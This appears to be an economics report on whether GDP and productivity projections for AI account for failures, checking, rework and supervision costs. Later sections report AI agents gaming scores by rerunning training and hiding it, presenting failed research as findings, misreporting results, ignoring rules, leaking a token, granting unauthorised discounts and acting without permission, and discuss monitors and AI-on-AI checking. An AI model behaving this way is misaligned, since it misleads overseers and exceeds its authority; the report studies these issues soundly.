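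A model that misinterprets a regulation in its answer may miss the mistake for the same reason when it grades that answer. It also grades from the conversation alone, and a user who discovers a week later that the notice period was wrong is unlikely to return to the chat to report it. Both problems would make the estimated success rate too high.

On the other hand, the API figure could be too low. Each record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so Claude may mark a step as a failure when the next step would have completed the task. Nobody knows how large these errors are.

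A system can also complete a task while exceeding its authority. The agent that collected overdue invoices by offering unauthorised discounts could well get a passing grade, because the money came in.

### Failure as a wasted attempt

When AI fails at a task, the user has lost the time spent on the attempt and still has to do the work. Multiplying by the success rate leaves out that lost time, because it treats a failed task as if the user had never tried AI.

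Suppose ten tasks each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time to 12 minutes, but a third of the attempts fail and a person has to redo those tasks by hand. The AI attempts take 2 hours and the repeats 3.3 hours, for a total of 5.3 hours instead of 10, a saving of 47%. The formula used by Appel and colleagues implies a saving of 66%. In logarithms, the actual gain is about 40% of what it would be with no failures, while the formula puts it at 67%. Applying the 40% figure to the whole estimate would leave about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 1.2.

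Appel and colleagues acknowledge other ways to adjust for reliability. Their method is reasonable if each task consists of smaller parts and workers use AI only on the parts where it works, because then nobody wastes an attempt. But the success rates come from work that users brought to Claude, so they apparently hadn't foreseen these failures. Still, a failed draft may contain something useful, and people often give up on a bad attempt early. The right figure is probably between 0.7 and 1.2, before any deduction for checking or unnoticed errors.

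### What later editions added

Anthropic didn't update the growth figures in the next two editions of its index, and the index's page lists no update after June 26, 2026. The company's newer projections for the whole economy, by Korinek and colleagues, appear in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. These projections start from assumptions about how capable AI will become and how widely firms will use it, not from measured success rates.

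Anthropic (2026) found in March that success depends partly on the user. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and 3 to 4 points more often after allowing for differences such as the kind of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, in which case reliability should improve as more people gain experience. Or the users who got poor results may have left.

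By June, Claude users were increasingly handing over long tasks to agents. Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical chat producing a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session with its coding agent, Claude Code, had a single human instruction. This removes many of the corrections that may have kept success rates high in long chats. The June edition gives no new success rate, but it includes a survey linked to usage data for about 9,700 Claude users, in which 86% reported gains in speed and 69% gains in quality. Those answers can't account for mistakes that users never noticed, and the survey left out people who rarely use Claude.

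### A firm that checks everything

Checking could take people considerable time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, include this cost in a theoretical model of a firm. AI handles the easier problems, which make up a share *c* of the total, and gets a fraction *h* of them wrong. Workers check every AI answer and redo the wrong ones. If doing a task by hand takes one unit of time, checking takes *v* and redoing takes *r*, then

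$$\text{worker time} = (1-c) + c\,(v + h\,r)$$

Suppose AI does half the tasks and gets 20% of them wrong. In one example, checking each AI task takes 0.5 units of worker time and redoing a failed one takes 0.8. The firm then needs 0.83 units per task on average, a saving of 17%. If the AI made no mistakes but workers kept checking, the saving would rise only to 25%. To reach 50%, the firm would also have to stop checking, which it can do only if it knows the AI is reliable. Most of the lost saving therefore comes from uncertainty about errors rather than from the errors themselves.

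With those checking and redoing times, AI saves labour as long as it is wrong less than 62.5% of the time:

$$h < \frac{1-v}{r} = \frac{1-0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

This limit is very tolerant because the workers in the model catch every mistake. Xu and colleagues have the firm check everything because a wrong answer could cost far more than the task is worth. But since no wrong answer gets through, the model never includes that loss.

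The limit gets stricter when the firm uses AI for problems its workers couldn't previously handle. In the model, only someone who could have solved a problem can check the answer, so the firm has to hire more knowledgeable people. At the wages in the same example, a worker who can solve the easiest 80% of problems earns about 45% more than one who can solve the easiest half. A more capable AI can therefore make each hour of checking more expensive, even if its error rate stays the same.

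### Faster tasks and longer queues

In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study a team that receives tasks at random times. In their model, some errors get past the reviewer and return later as extra work.

In their main example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, and the time varies little. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on each draft. In 15% of cases, the reviewer misses an error that later takes an average of about 2.3 hours to repair, while the other 85% need no further work. The average time with AI is 0.85 hours per task, 15% less than by hand.

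If the team measured only the time until it handed over each draft, it would report a 50% saving. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that macroeconomic estimates can overstate gains in this way because they combine exposure with average savings and may miss work that has merely moved elsewhere. Their example supports this argument, but they chose its numbers for illustration rather than measuring them at a real firm.

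They also argue that an accurate average isn't enough. The average wait before the team starts on a task is

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,E[T^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,E[T])}$$

where λ is the number of tasks that arrive per hour, *T* is the time each one takes, and *E* means the average. The formula squares the time, so one three-hour task adds as much to the top line as nine one-hour tasks. A few long repairs can therefore make everyone wait longer, even if the typical task is quick.

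When tasks arrive at an average rate of 0.5 an hour, AI lengthens the wait from 33 minutes to 42. Above about 0.76 an hour, the team is so busy that the time AI saves outweighs the occasional long repair, and AI shortens the wait. At 0.9 an hour, it cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

The slowdown is milder than those waits suggest. At one task every two hours, the total time from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes with or without AI, because the longer wait cancels out the shorter work. A projection would count the 15% as a productivity gain, even though this firm couldn't reduce its staff without making clients wait longer for finished work. For a very busy team, the 15% understates the benefit, since clients also get their work back much sooner. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore make a stronger case that averages can mislead than that they always mislead in the same direction.

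In the model, checking could also get worse under pressure, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. A busy reviewer therefore sensibly checks only the riskier drafts. In another example, more of the drafts become risky, and checking takes up more of the team's time. The reviewer responds by raising the threshold for checking from an 11% chance of error to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong goes through unread. An economist who measured the share of missed errors in a quiet month would underestimate the share missed in a busy one.

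### One formula for all the costs

A simple illustration puts these costs together. If a person can do a task at a cost of 1, the saving from using AI is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - a - v - (1-p)\,[(1-u)\,r + u\,d]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | cost of the AI attempt, including the user's time | 0.2 |
| *v* | cost of checking the output | 0.1 |
| *p* | probability that the attempt succeeds | 0.7 |
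| *r* | cost of redoing a failed task | 1 |
| *u* | share of failures that the check misses | 0.1 |
| *d* | average damage from a missed failure | 3 |

The values are invented, though the first matches Anthropic's 80% time saving and the success rate is close to the one for chats. After the attempt and the check, the saving is 0.7. Failures reduce it by 0.3 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.36, to 0.34. The saving would be 0.8 if the system always worked and nobody checked it. Rework accounts for 0.27 of the 0.46 difference, checking for 0.10 and damage for 0.09.

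Damage is the smallest item here but the hardest to estimate. The saving disappears when *d* reaches about 14. Most missed errors are harmless, but *d* is an average, so a few expensive ones can bring it close to that level. If one missed failure in a hundred costs a thousand times as much as the task, as a payment to the wrong bank account easily could, those failures add 10 to *d*.

Checking is worthwhile in this example because without it every failure would go unnoticed, and the saving of 0.34 would become a loss of 0.1. But if the damage fell entirely on other people, the firm would do better not to check, because it would save 0.8 while others lost 0.9. Both the firm's own accounts and a survey of firms that use AI would then show an excellent return.

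The three parts of the controllability assumption affect costs in different ways. Reliability mostly affects *p*. An adherence failure also counts as a failed attempt, even if the output looks fine, and may be harder to spot. Better correctability, such as a week's hold on payments to changed bank accounts, lowers *u* and *d*.

The formula assumes that people never make mistakes and that a person redoes every failure the check catches. Relaxing either assumption would increase the saving from AI. If people also got 5% of tasks wrong without anyone noticing, and each error did the same damage of 3, the human cost would be 1.15, both for doing a task and for redoing a failed one. AI would then save 39% of the human cost instead of 34%. If the firm instead ran the AI a second time before turning to a person, and the second attempt succeeded as often as the first, the saving would be about 0.43.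 A second attempt helps less if the task is hard for the model, because it will probably fail again.

### Applying the cut to a GDP estimate

The saving of 0.34 is 42.5% of the 0.8 the system would save if it always worked. Multiplying the headline estimates by 42.5% gives the following figures.

| Estimate | Published figure | After a proportional cut |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, level of world GDP | 7% | 3.0% |
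| Penn Wharton, level of US GDP by 2035 | 1.5% | 0.64% |
| Acemoglu, level of US TFP | 0.66% | 0.28% |
| OECD, US TFP growth, high end | 0.6 points a year | 0.26 points a year |

The same fall in savings, from 0.8 to 0.34, would remove about three-quarters of Anthropic's 1.8 points a year, leaving roughly 0.5, because Anthropic's economists measure savings in logarithms. A proportional cut would leave about 0.8 points.

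These are sensitivity tests, not corrected forecasts. The cut would be smaller if firms could tell good uses from bad ones. Suppose the 0.34 were an average of two equally common kinds of task, one with a saving of 0.78 and the other with a loss of 0.10. By dropping the second kind, firms would raise the average across all tasks to 0.39. The improvement is modest because firms avoid the loss of 0.10 on those tasks but still miss the 0.8 they would have saved if the system always worked.

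A proportional cut also assumes that the published estimates are based on savings that leave out failures. This is largely true of Anthropic's 80%. Acemoglu's 27% comes from workplace and laboratory experiments, where people may already have spent time correcting the output. Deducting the full 0.46 from 0.27 would turn the saving into a loss of 0.19, which is hard to reconcile with the gains those experiments found. Either failures in the experiments were much rarer or wasted much less time than in this example, or the experiments didn't count all the time lost to them.

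## Whether measured workplace gains already include the cost of errors

Whether an economist should deduct the cost of failure from a measured saving, such as Acemoglu's 27%, depends on when the experimenters stopped timing the task.

In the worked example above, where doing a task by hand is set at 1, an experimenter who stops timing when the worker hands in a checked draft will measure a saving of 0.70. The saving falls to 0.43 if the experimenter also counts the work of redoing failures, and to 0.34 if they count the effects of unnoticed errors as well. An economist should therefore deduct another 0.36 from 0.70 but only 0.09 from 0.43, which already accounts for the rework.

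### Writing, customer service and programming

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues name writing, programming and call centres as the areas where field tests have shown gains, and add that some efforts elsewhere have been disappointing. The projections drew heavily on one early study of each area.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023. Each did two short writing assignments, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half of them could use ChatGPT on the second. ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 16. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI, and gave the ChatGPT group higher marks. Sloppy work handed in to save time would have lowered those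 marks.

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that didn't require precise factual accuracy, partly because checking every assertion could have exceeded their budget for graders. The participants did little checking either. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its output unedited, and most of those who did edit spent two minutes or less on it. In a job where the facts matter, somebody has to check them, and Noy and Zhang expect this to reduce the time saved. If checking took five minutes, the saving would fall from 11 minutes to 6, or from about 40% to 22%, and Acemoglu's average of 27% would become 18%. But a fifth of the ChatGPT group never used it and some of the control group did, so the saving for actual users was probably larger than 40%.

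The customer service study comes much closer to a net figure. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 human support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Over several months, the company gave 1,636 of them a tool that suggested replies. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after getting the tool with those of colleagues who didn't have it yet. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The projections use 14%, from an earlier version of the paper.

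A suggestion that didn't solve the customer's problem added nothing to the count of problems solved per hour, and that hour already included the time agents spent reading and rejecting bad suggestions. The share of chats resolved stayed at about 82%, and customer satisfaction barely changed. Deducting ordinary mistakes from the 15% gain would therefore count most of them twice. The measure can still count advice that seems to work but fails later as a success. For example, a business owner who gets the wrong payroll setting may leave the chat satisfied and discover the mistake at the end of the tax year.

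Quality also fell slightly among the best agents, which the average doesn't show, yet they followed the tool's suggestions more over time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, seems to show the same pattern. Average customer ratings apparently rose from 2.2 to 3.0 among the weakest fifth of agents and fell from 4.0 to 3.8 among the best. Some of this may be due to chance, since agents who had an unusually good or bad spell before the experiment would tend to move back towards the average.

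Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers to write a web server, a program that answers requests from browsers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, those with an AI assistant finished about twice as quickly. A server that doesn't answer requests is broken, so an exercise like this can catch outright failure. It can't reveal security holes that nobody attacks, or tangled code that nobody has to change later.

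Later trials at real companies found smaller gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three of them, covering 4,867 developers, and reports 26% more completed tasks, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. Halving the time per task would have meant 100% more completed tasks. But developers spend much of their week on things other than writing code, so the difference isn't necessarily due to errors.

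### A task beyond the model's competence

Noy and Zhang's tasks suited the model, but Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, also tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants on a task that didn't. On tasks within the model's competence, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). On the task beyond the model's competence, consultants with AI did worse than those without it.

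Consultants can always ignore the AI, so if access to it lowers their performance, some of them must have trusted output they should have discarded. Such a result counts against the argument that users weed out bad uses, at least where they don't get quick feedback. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) likewise treats the gains as dependent on users' ability to evaluate the output.

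How much this matters depends on how often such tasks come up and what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a consultant does ten equally expensive jobs. AI saves 25% on nine of them, and on the tenth it makes a wrong recommendation 20 percentage points more likely. The savings add up to 2.25 times the cost of one job, so the expected cost of the added errors exceeds them if a wrong recommendation costs the client more than about eleven times what the job did. An error that expensive is plausible in advice on closing a factory but far-fetched in a slide on market trends.

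### Programmers who were slower than they thought

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes two trials in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

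These programmers had to keep working with the code afterwards, so they had good reason to check and correct it before finishing a task. Their recorded time should include most of that work, which makes the result closer to a net figure than that of the web server exercise. Despite the slowdown, they believed on average that AI had made them about 20% faster, an overestimate of 40 percentage points. A firm that relied on their opinion would therefore have concluded that the tool was worth paying for.

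The 19% figure comes from a trial of tools that are now well out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, but neither result rules out a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time each task took.

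Time may be the wrong measure anyway. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected a gap because people use AI for extras they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. Tripling speed cuts the labor cost of a given task by 67%, while raising value 1.4 to 2 times cuts the labor cost of a given amount of value by 29% to 50%. An economist who used the first figure would overstate the gain even if the AI never made a mistake. Both figures are self-reported, and the 40-point error in the first trial is a reason to discount them.

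### Twice as many code changes

The best evidence on errors in a real workplace comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The target was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

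He and colleagues attribute less than that to AI. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, and some of their alternative methods give smaller increases. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. In parts of the code created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

Output rose while the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which seems to support the projections. But over the same period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, as automated review replaced human review.

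A company reverses a change only when somebody notices a fault, so the reversal rate can stay flat while more faults go unnoticed. Suppose 5 of every 100 changes are faulty and people catch 4 of them. If 8 are later faulty and people catch half, the company still reverses 4% of changes, but the faults left in the product rise from 1 to 4 per 100 changes. This effect is limited, because customers notice when software stops working, even if no colleague read the code. He and colleagues reasonably read the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that reversals don't capture defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

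Part of the measured gain may also be repair work. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests on the same measure. If bug fixes made up a fifth of pull requests at the start, the rest grew only 1.6-fold. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced. If AI had introduced them, the company would be counting rework as output, and deducting it would correct the measured gain without counting the errors twice.

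The AI was cheap by comparison. Spending on the main tool reached $856 per developer a month, or roughly $20 per pull request. Reviewers' time was scarcer. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work to later stages. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

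| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues find that all the tools together, including autonomous agents, increase commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the autonomous agents in the study couldn't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

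Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The best fit to the autocomplete data has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the people who have to deal with it. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *g* and human effort stays the same, these values imply that the next stage grows by a factor of

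$$\left(0.75\,g^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

The result never exceeds 1.59, however large *g* gets. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases, gives about 9% more releases whether AI triples the amount of code or increases it without limit. Interactive agents did better than the formula predicts at the intermediate stages, presumably because they also help with the later work. The limit should therefore rise as AI takes over more stages.

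Demirer and colleagues found that app releases across four marketplaces have increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

Evidence from outside software is thinner. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time, and the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours. The 3% is consistent with the larger savings found in experiments, because a worker who saves 30% of the time on tasks that fill a tenth of the week saves 3% overall. But pay and hours don't measure output, so the Danish records can't show whether workers used the saved time to produce more or to fix errors.

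### Which explanations the data can separate

AI tends to write longer code, which inflates the count of lines and explains some of the gap between code and releases. But longer code can't explain the drop from commits to releases.

There is direct evidence of a shortage of reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than similar ones by the same author. They did not go through more rounds of revision, which suggests that they waited longer rather than needing more repair. However, the labels were not assigned at random, and developers may have used AI for different kinds of work.

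Rework is harder to isolate because the GitHub data don't distinguish a reviewer who has no time from one who keeps sending back bad code. Both delay the release. The elasticity of 0.25 may therefore already include some of the cost of errors. Adjusting a projection for bottlenecks and then for failures, as Anthropic's economists did, could deduct part of that cost twice if the elasticity comes from data like these.

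The remaining possible explanation is weak demand, and Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish bad apps from good ones that users haven't found yet. The difference matters for a forecast because users will eventually find the good apps, so those gains will only be delayed, while the hours spent on bad apps are lost.

### What a decisive study would measure

A better study would assign AI to whole teams at random, because developers who can choose their tasks use AI on the ones that suit it best. It would count everyone's hours, including those of reviewers and of people who repair faults a year later, and trace each repair to the original work. Outside experts would audit a random sample of work from both groups, since people also make mistakes that nobody notices. They would apply the same care throughout, so that a drop in everyday checking wouldn't be mistaken for a drop in errors.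 The study would count as output only what customers use or pay for, and would ask those customers what losses the errors had caused them.

Recruiting would be difficult. METR considered assigning AI access by developer instead of by task, but expects even more developers would refuse to take part. A company could run such a study more easily by giving new tools to some teams six months before others, although that would only compare newer AI with older AI.

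Measuring the risk of rare disasters requires a much larger sample. If a trial of 800 tasks contains no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270, using the standard 95% limit of three divided by the number of tasks. If a disaster costs a thousand times as much as a task, the expected loss per task could be almost four times the task's cost, and the trial would have missed it. With 100,000 tasks and no disaster, the upper limit on that loss falls to 3% of the task's cost. Large software companies already have records of that many AI-written changes, but they would also need to know which ones caused an incident.

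## Whether supervision gets cheaper as AI systems work alone

Most workplace experiments tested assistants, whose output a person read before using it. Larger projected gains, such as McKinsey's $2.9 trillion, depend mainly on agents, and people see little of what an agent does between the instruction and the result.

Suppose a market report takes an analyst ten hours by hand. With an AI assistant it takes seven hours, including the time to read every line, which is a saving of 30%. An agent writes the whole report after 15 minutes of instructions from the analyst. The saving is then about 78% if the analyst spends two hours checking the report, and about 98% if nobody checks it.

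An economist can't use the 30% from an experiment with assistants to choose between 78% and 98%. Checking takes up almost nine-tenths of the analyst's remaining time, so a faster agent would save little more. To get from 78% to 98%, the firm has to stop checking the agent's work. It also loses the corrections that people make during a task, which probably explain why long tasks succeeded more often in chats than in Anthropic's API data.

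### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the limit on growth will be how much AI work people can check, rather than how much AI can do. Their model gives each task a cost of automating it and a cost of verifying the result. In its simpler version these are

$$c_A = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H = w\,\frac{t}{S}$$

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. In the second equation, *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the result was good, and *S* is the checker's experience. The delay *t* can be milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, or years for a venture capital investment.

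Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating every task but does not change the cost of verification. Experience may decline, because people gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. If people do half as much of that work and nothing replaces the practice, their experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles.

Hiring better experts may not help. If an expert with twice the experience needs half the time but charges three times as much, each check costs 50% more. (On that assumption a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, which sits awkwardly with the previous argument unless scarcity pushes up the pay of the experts who remain.)

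Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than paying a worker, and they check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check, and they expect it to widen. The danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

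| Share of all tasks | Now | After AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 40% | 80% |
| Cheap to automate and affordable to check | 30% | 40% |
| Cheap to automate but too expensive to check | 10% | 40% |

Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

In their model, only verified AI work adds to the economy's productive capacity. AI does twice as many tasks in the second column as in the first, but its useful contribution rises by only a third. An economist who applied one average saving to all the automated tasks would project that the gain doubles too. Measured activity can rise much faster than the useful contribution, because a firm can sell an unchecked report at the same price as a checked one until somebody finds a mistake.

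The model also has a term for the harm:

$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)\,L$$

*L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share of it that people verify, and τ measures how closely the systems follow human intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, *L* doubles and *s* falls from 75% to 50%, so the amount of unverified work quadruples. The harm also quadruples, even if the systems follow intentions as well as before.

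### What the model assumes about unread work

The strict limit on growth comes from the model's assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to output, even when τ is 1 and every system does exactly what people want. But a correct report is useful whether or not anyone checked it. If 90% of the unchecked work in the example is right, AI's useful contribution rises from 39 to 76 instead of from 30 to 40, before subtracting the damage from the other 10%. The result then depends on how often unchecked work fails and how much damage those failures do.

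The verification cost doesn't depend on the error rate either. It rises in proportion to the delay, even though a tax return doesn't take longer to check when the tax authority takes three years to respond. Catalini and colleagues answer that the checker remains responsible for the result throughout the delay. That responsibility is a real cost, but it is more like an insurance premium than a wage, and the premium should fall as errors become rarer.

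### Three ways to supervise more cheaply

Falling error rates reduce the need to check. With the invented costs from the earlier calculation that combined checking and repair, checking every task is no longer worthwhile once AI fails on fewer than about 5.6% of them. If a missed failure cost 30 times as much as the task instead of 3 times, that threshold would fall to 0.4%. So if firms trust agents with decisions where mistakes cost more, agents need to be much more reliable than assistants before firms can stop checking every task.

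If a firm supervises AI by checking a random sample of tasks, the cost doesn't have to grow with the amount of work. A firm that checks 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Those checks cover 3% of the work if the agent did 10,000 tasks, but only 0.003% if it did ten million. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will have to sample, but they count the unsampled work as unverified. A sample can still provide evidence about the rest of the work, as when a factory tests one bolt in a thousand, provided that the bolts all come from the same machine and a bad one is easy to recognise. The firm would need a new sample whenever the model or the work changed.

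One AI system can also check another's work. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and a second system catches 90% of those errors, leaving 1% of tasks with an undetected error. If the second system shares the misunderstanding behind half of the errors and misses all of those, but still catches 90% of the rest, 5.5% of tasks have an undetected error. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting confidence false because the recorded share of verified work rises while many errors go undetected.

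A monitor that misses some violations could still save people a great deal of time. Suppose 100 out of a million agent tasks include an unauthorised action. If a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks, people would have about 10,000 cases to read instead of a million. They would miss ten violations, and they would have to stay attentive even though more than 99% of the flags were false alarms.

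An intermediate view is that supervision gets cheaper but never disappears. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, model the people who evaluate AI systems, audit them, handle exceptions and update the standards. This work builds up a stock of AI capability, which wears out as tasks, rules and software change. In the long run the share of labour that it needs is

$$s^* = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{\gamma\,\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

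where γ is how strongly output responds to AI capability, δ is how fast the capability wears out, *r* is the interest rate and 1 − α is the weight of labour in production. Ansari and colleagues put the share at 5% to 7%. For illustration, setting γ to 0.05, δ to 0.3, *r* to 0.05 and 1 − α to two-thirds gives 6%. Halving the rate of wear lowers this only to 5.3%, so slower change would not save much labour.

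If 6% of workers moved from other production to supervising AI, output would fall by about 4% before counting what they contribute in their new role. That loss is larger than the 1.5% gain in the Penn Wharton projection. Their supervision also makes the AI more productive, so the net effect could easily be positive, but a forecast that omits these workers ignores a loss as large as many of the projected gains.

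### Research by agents

Research is a hard test of whether supervision gets cheaper, because a paper can look finished and still be worthless. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days and $3,000 of model use, with computing power for experiments provided separately. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

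The agents did all the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced two complete papers. The graders rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and then presented the failures as findings.

Expert grading took days. The agents used only about $1,000 to $1,250 of their model budgets, about what two days of an expert's time would have cost at $600 a day. In ordinary work a manager could reject such a paper sooner, but would need longer to judge a better one.

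Those rejections concern reliability. The evidence on adherence is mixed. The agents ignored rules on paper length and on how long to explore, and one of them put an access token, which works like a password, into its code repository. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make the papers look better. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught it each time.

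That is good evidence for letting AI check facts. AI was less useful for judging whether the research was worth doing. The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the human graders' criticisms, but it didn't make the fatal ones stand out from minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

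Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same faults, and the agent again reported its negative result honestly.

The same model behaved worse in a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't work.

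Both models reported inflated results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation moves a score by about one point, the best of ten runs will be 1.5 points too high on average. Sol's write-up did not disclose the reruns, so a supervisor would have had to read the logs to find them.

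So Sol was honest in one project and misleading in another. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's task had a score to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues relied on reviewers. This would fit the argument by Catalini and colleagues that agents pursue what people measure to the detriment of what those people want. The two tests differed in too many ways to show whether this is the reason, but a firm that finds no problems in a sample of one kind of work shouldn't assume that other kinds are free of them.

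Newer models are better at office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI had failed every task. But when work meets only two-thirds of the requirements, someone still has to check it to find out what is missing.

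METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR specialises in such measurements, so an ordinary firm will presumably find them even harder.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

Better performance on a task doesn't guarantee better adherence. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol led a test of command-line work while OpenAI's own documentation said the model sometimes cheated.

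Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both counts. OpenAI describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This supports the view that supervision can get cheaper, although if a firm halves the rate of misbehaviour but doubles the number of tasks, it will have as many incidents as before.

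In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which could complete harder tasks without human help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

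In the model of Catalini and colleagues, adherence declines steadily as the measurability gap widens. OpenAI's record looks more erratic, since a clear improvement was followed by a setback. Forecasters cannot simply extend either trend.

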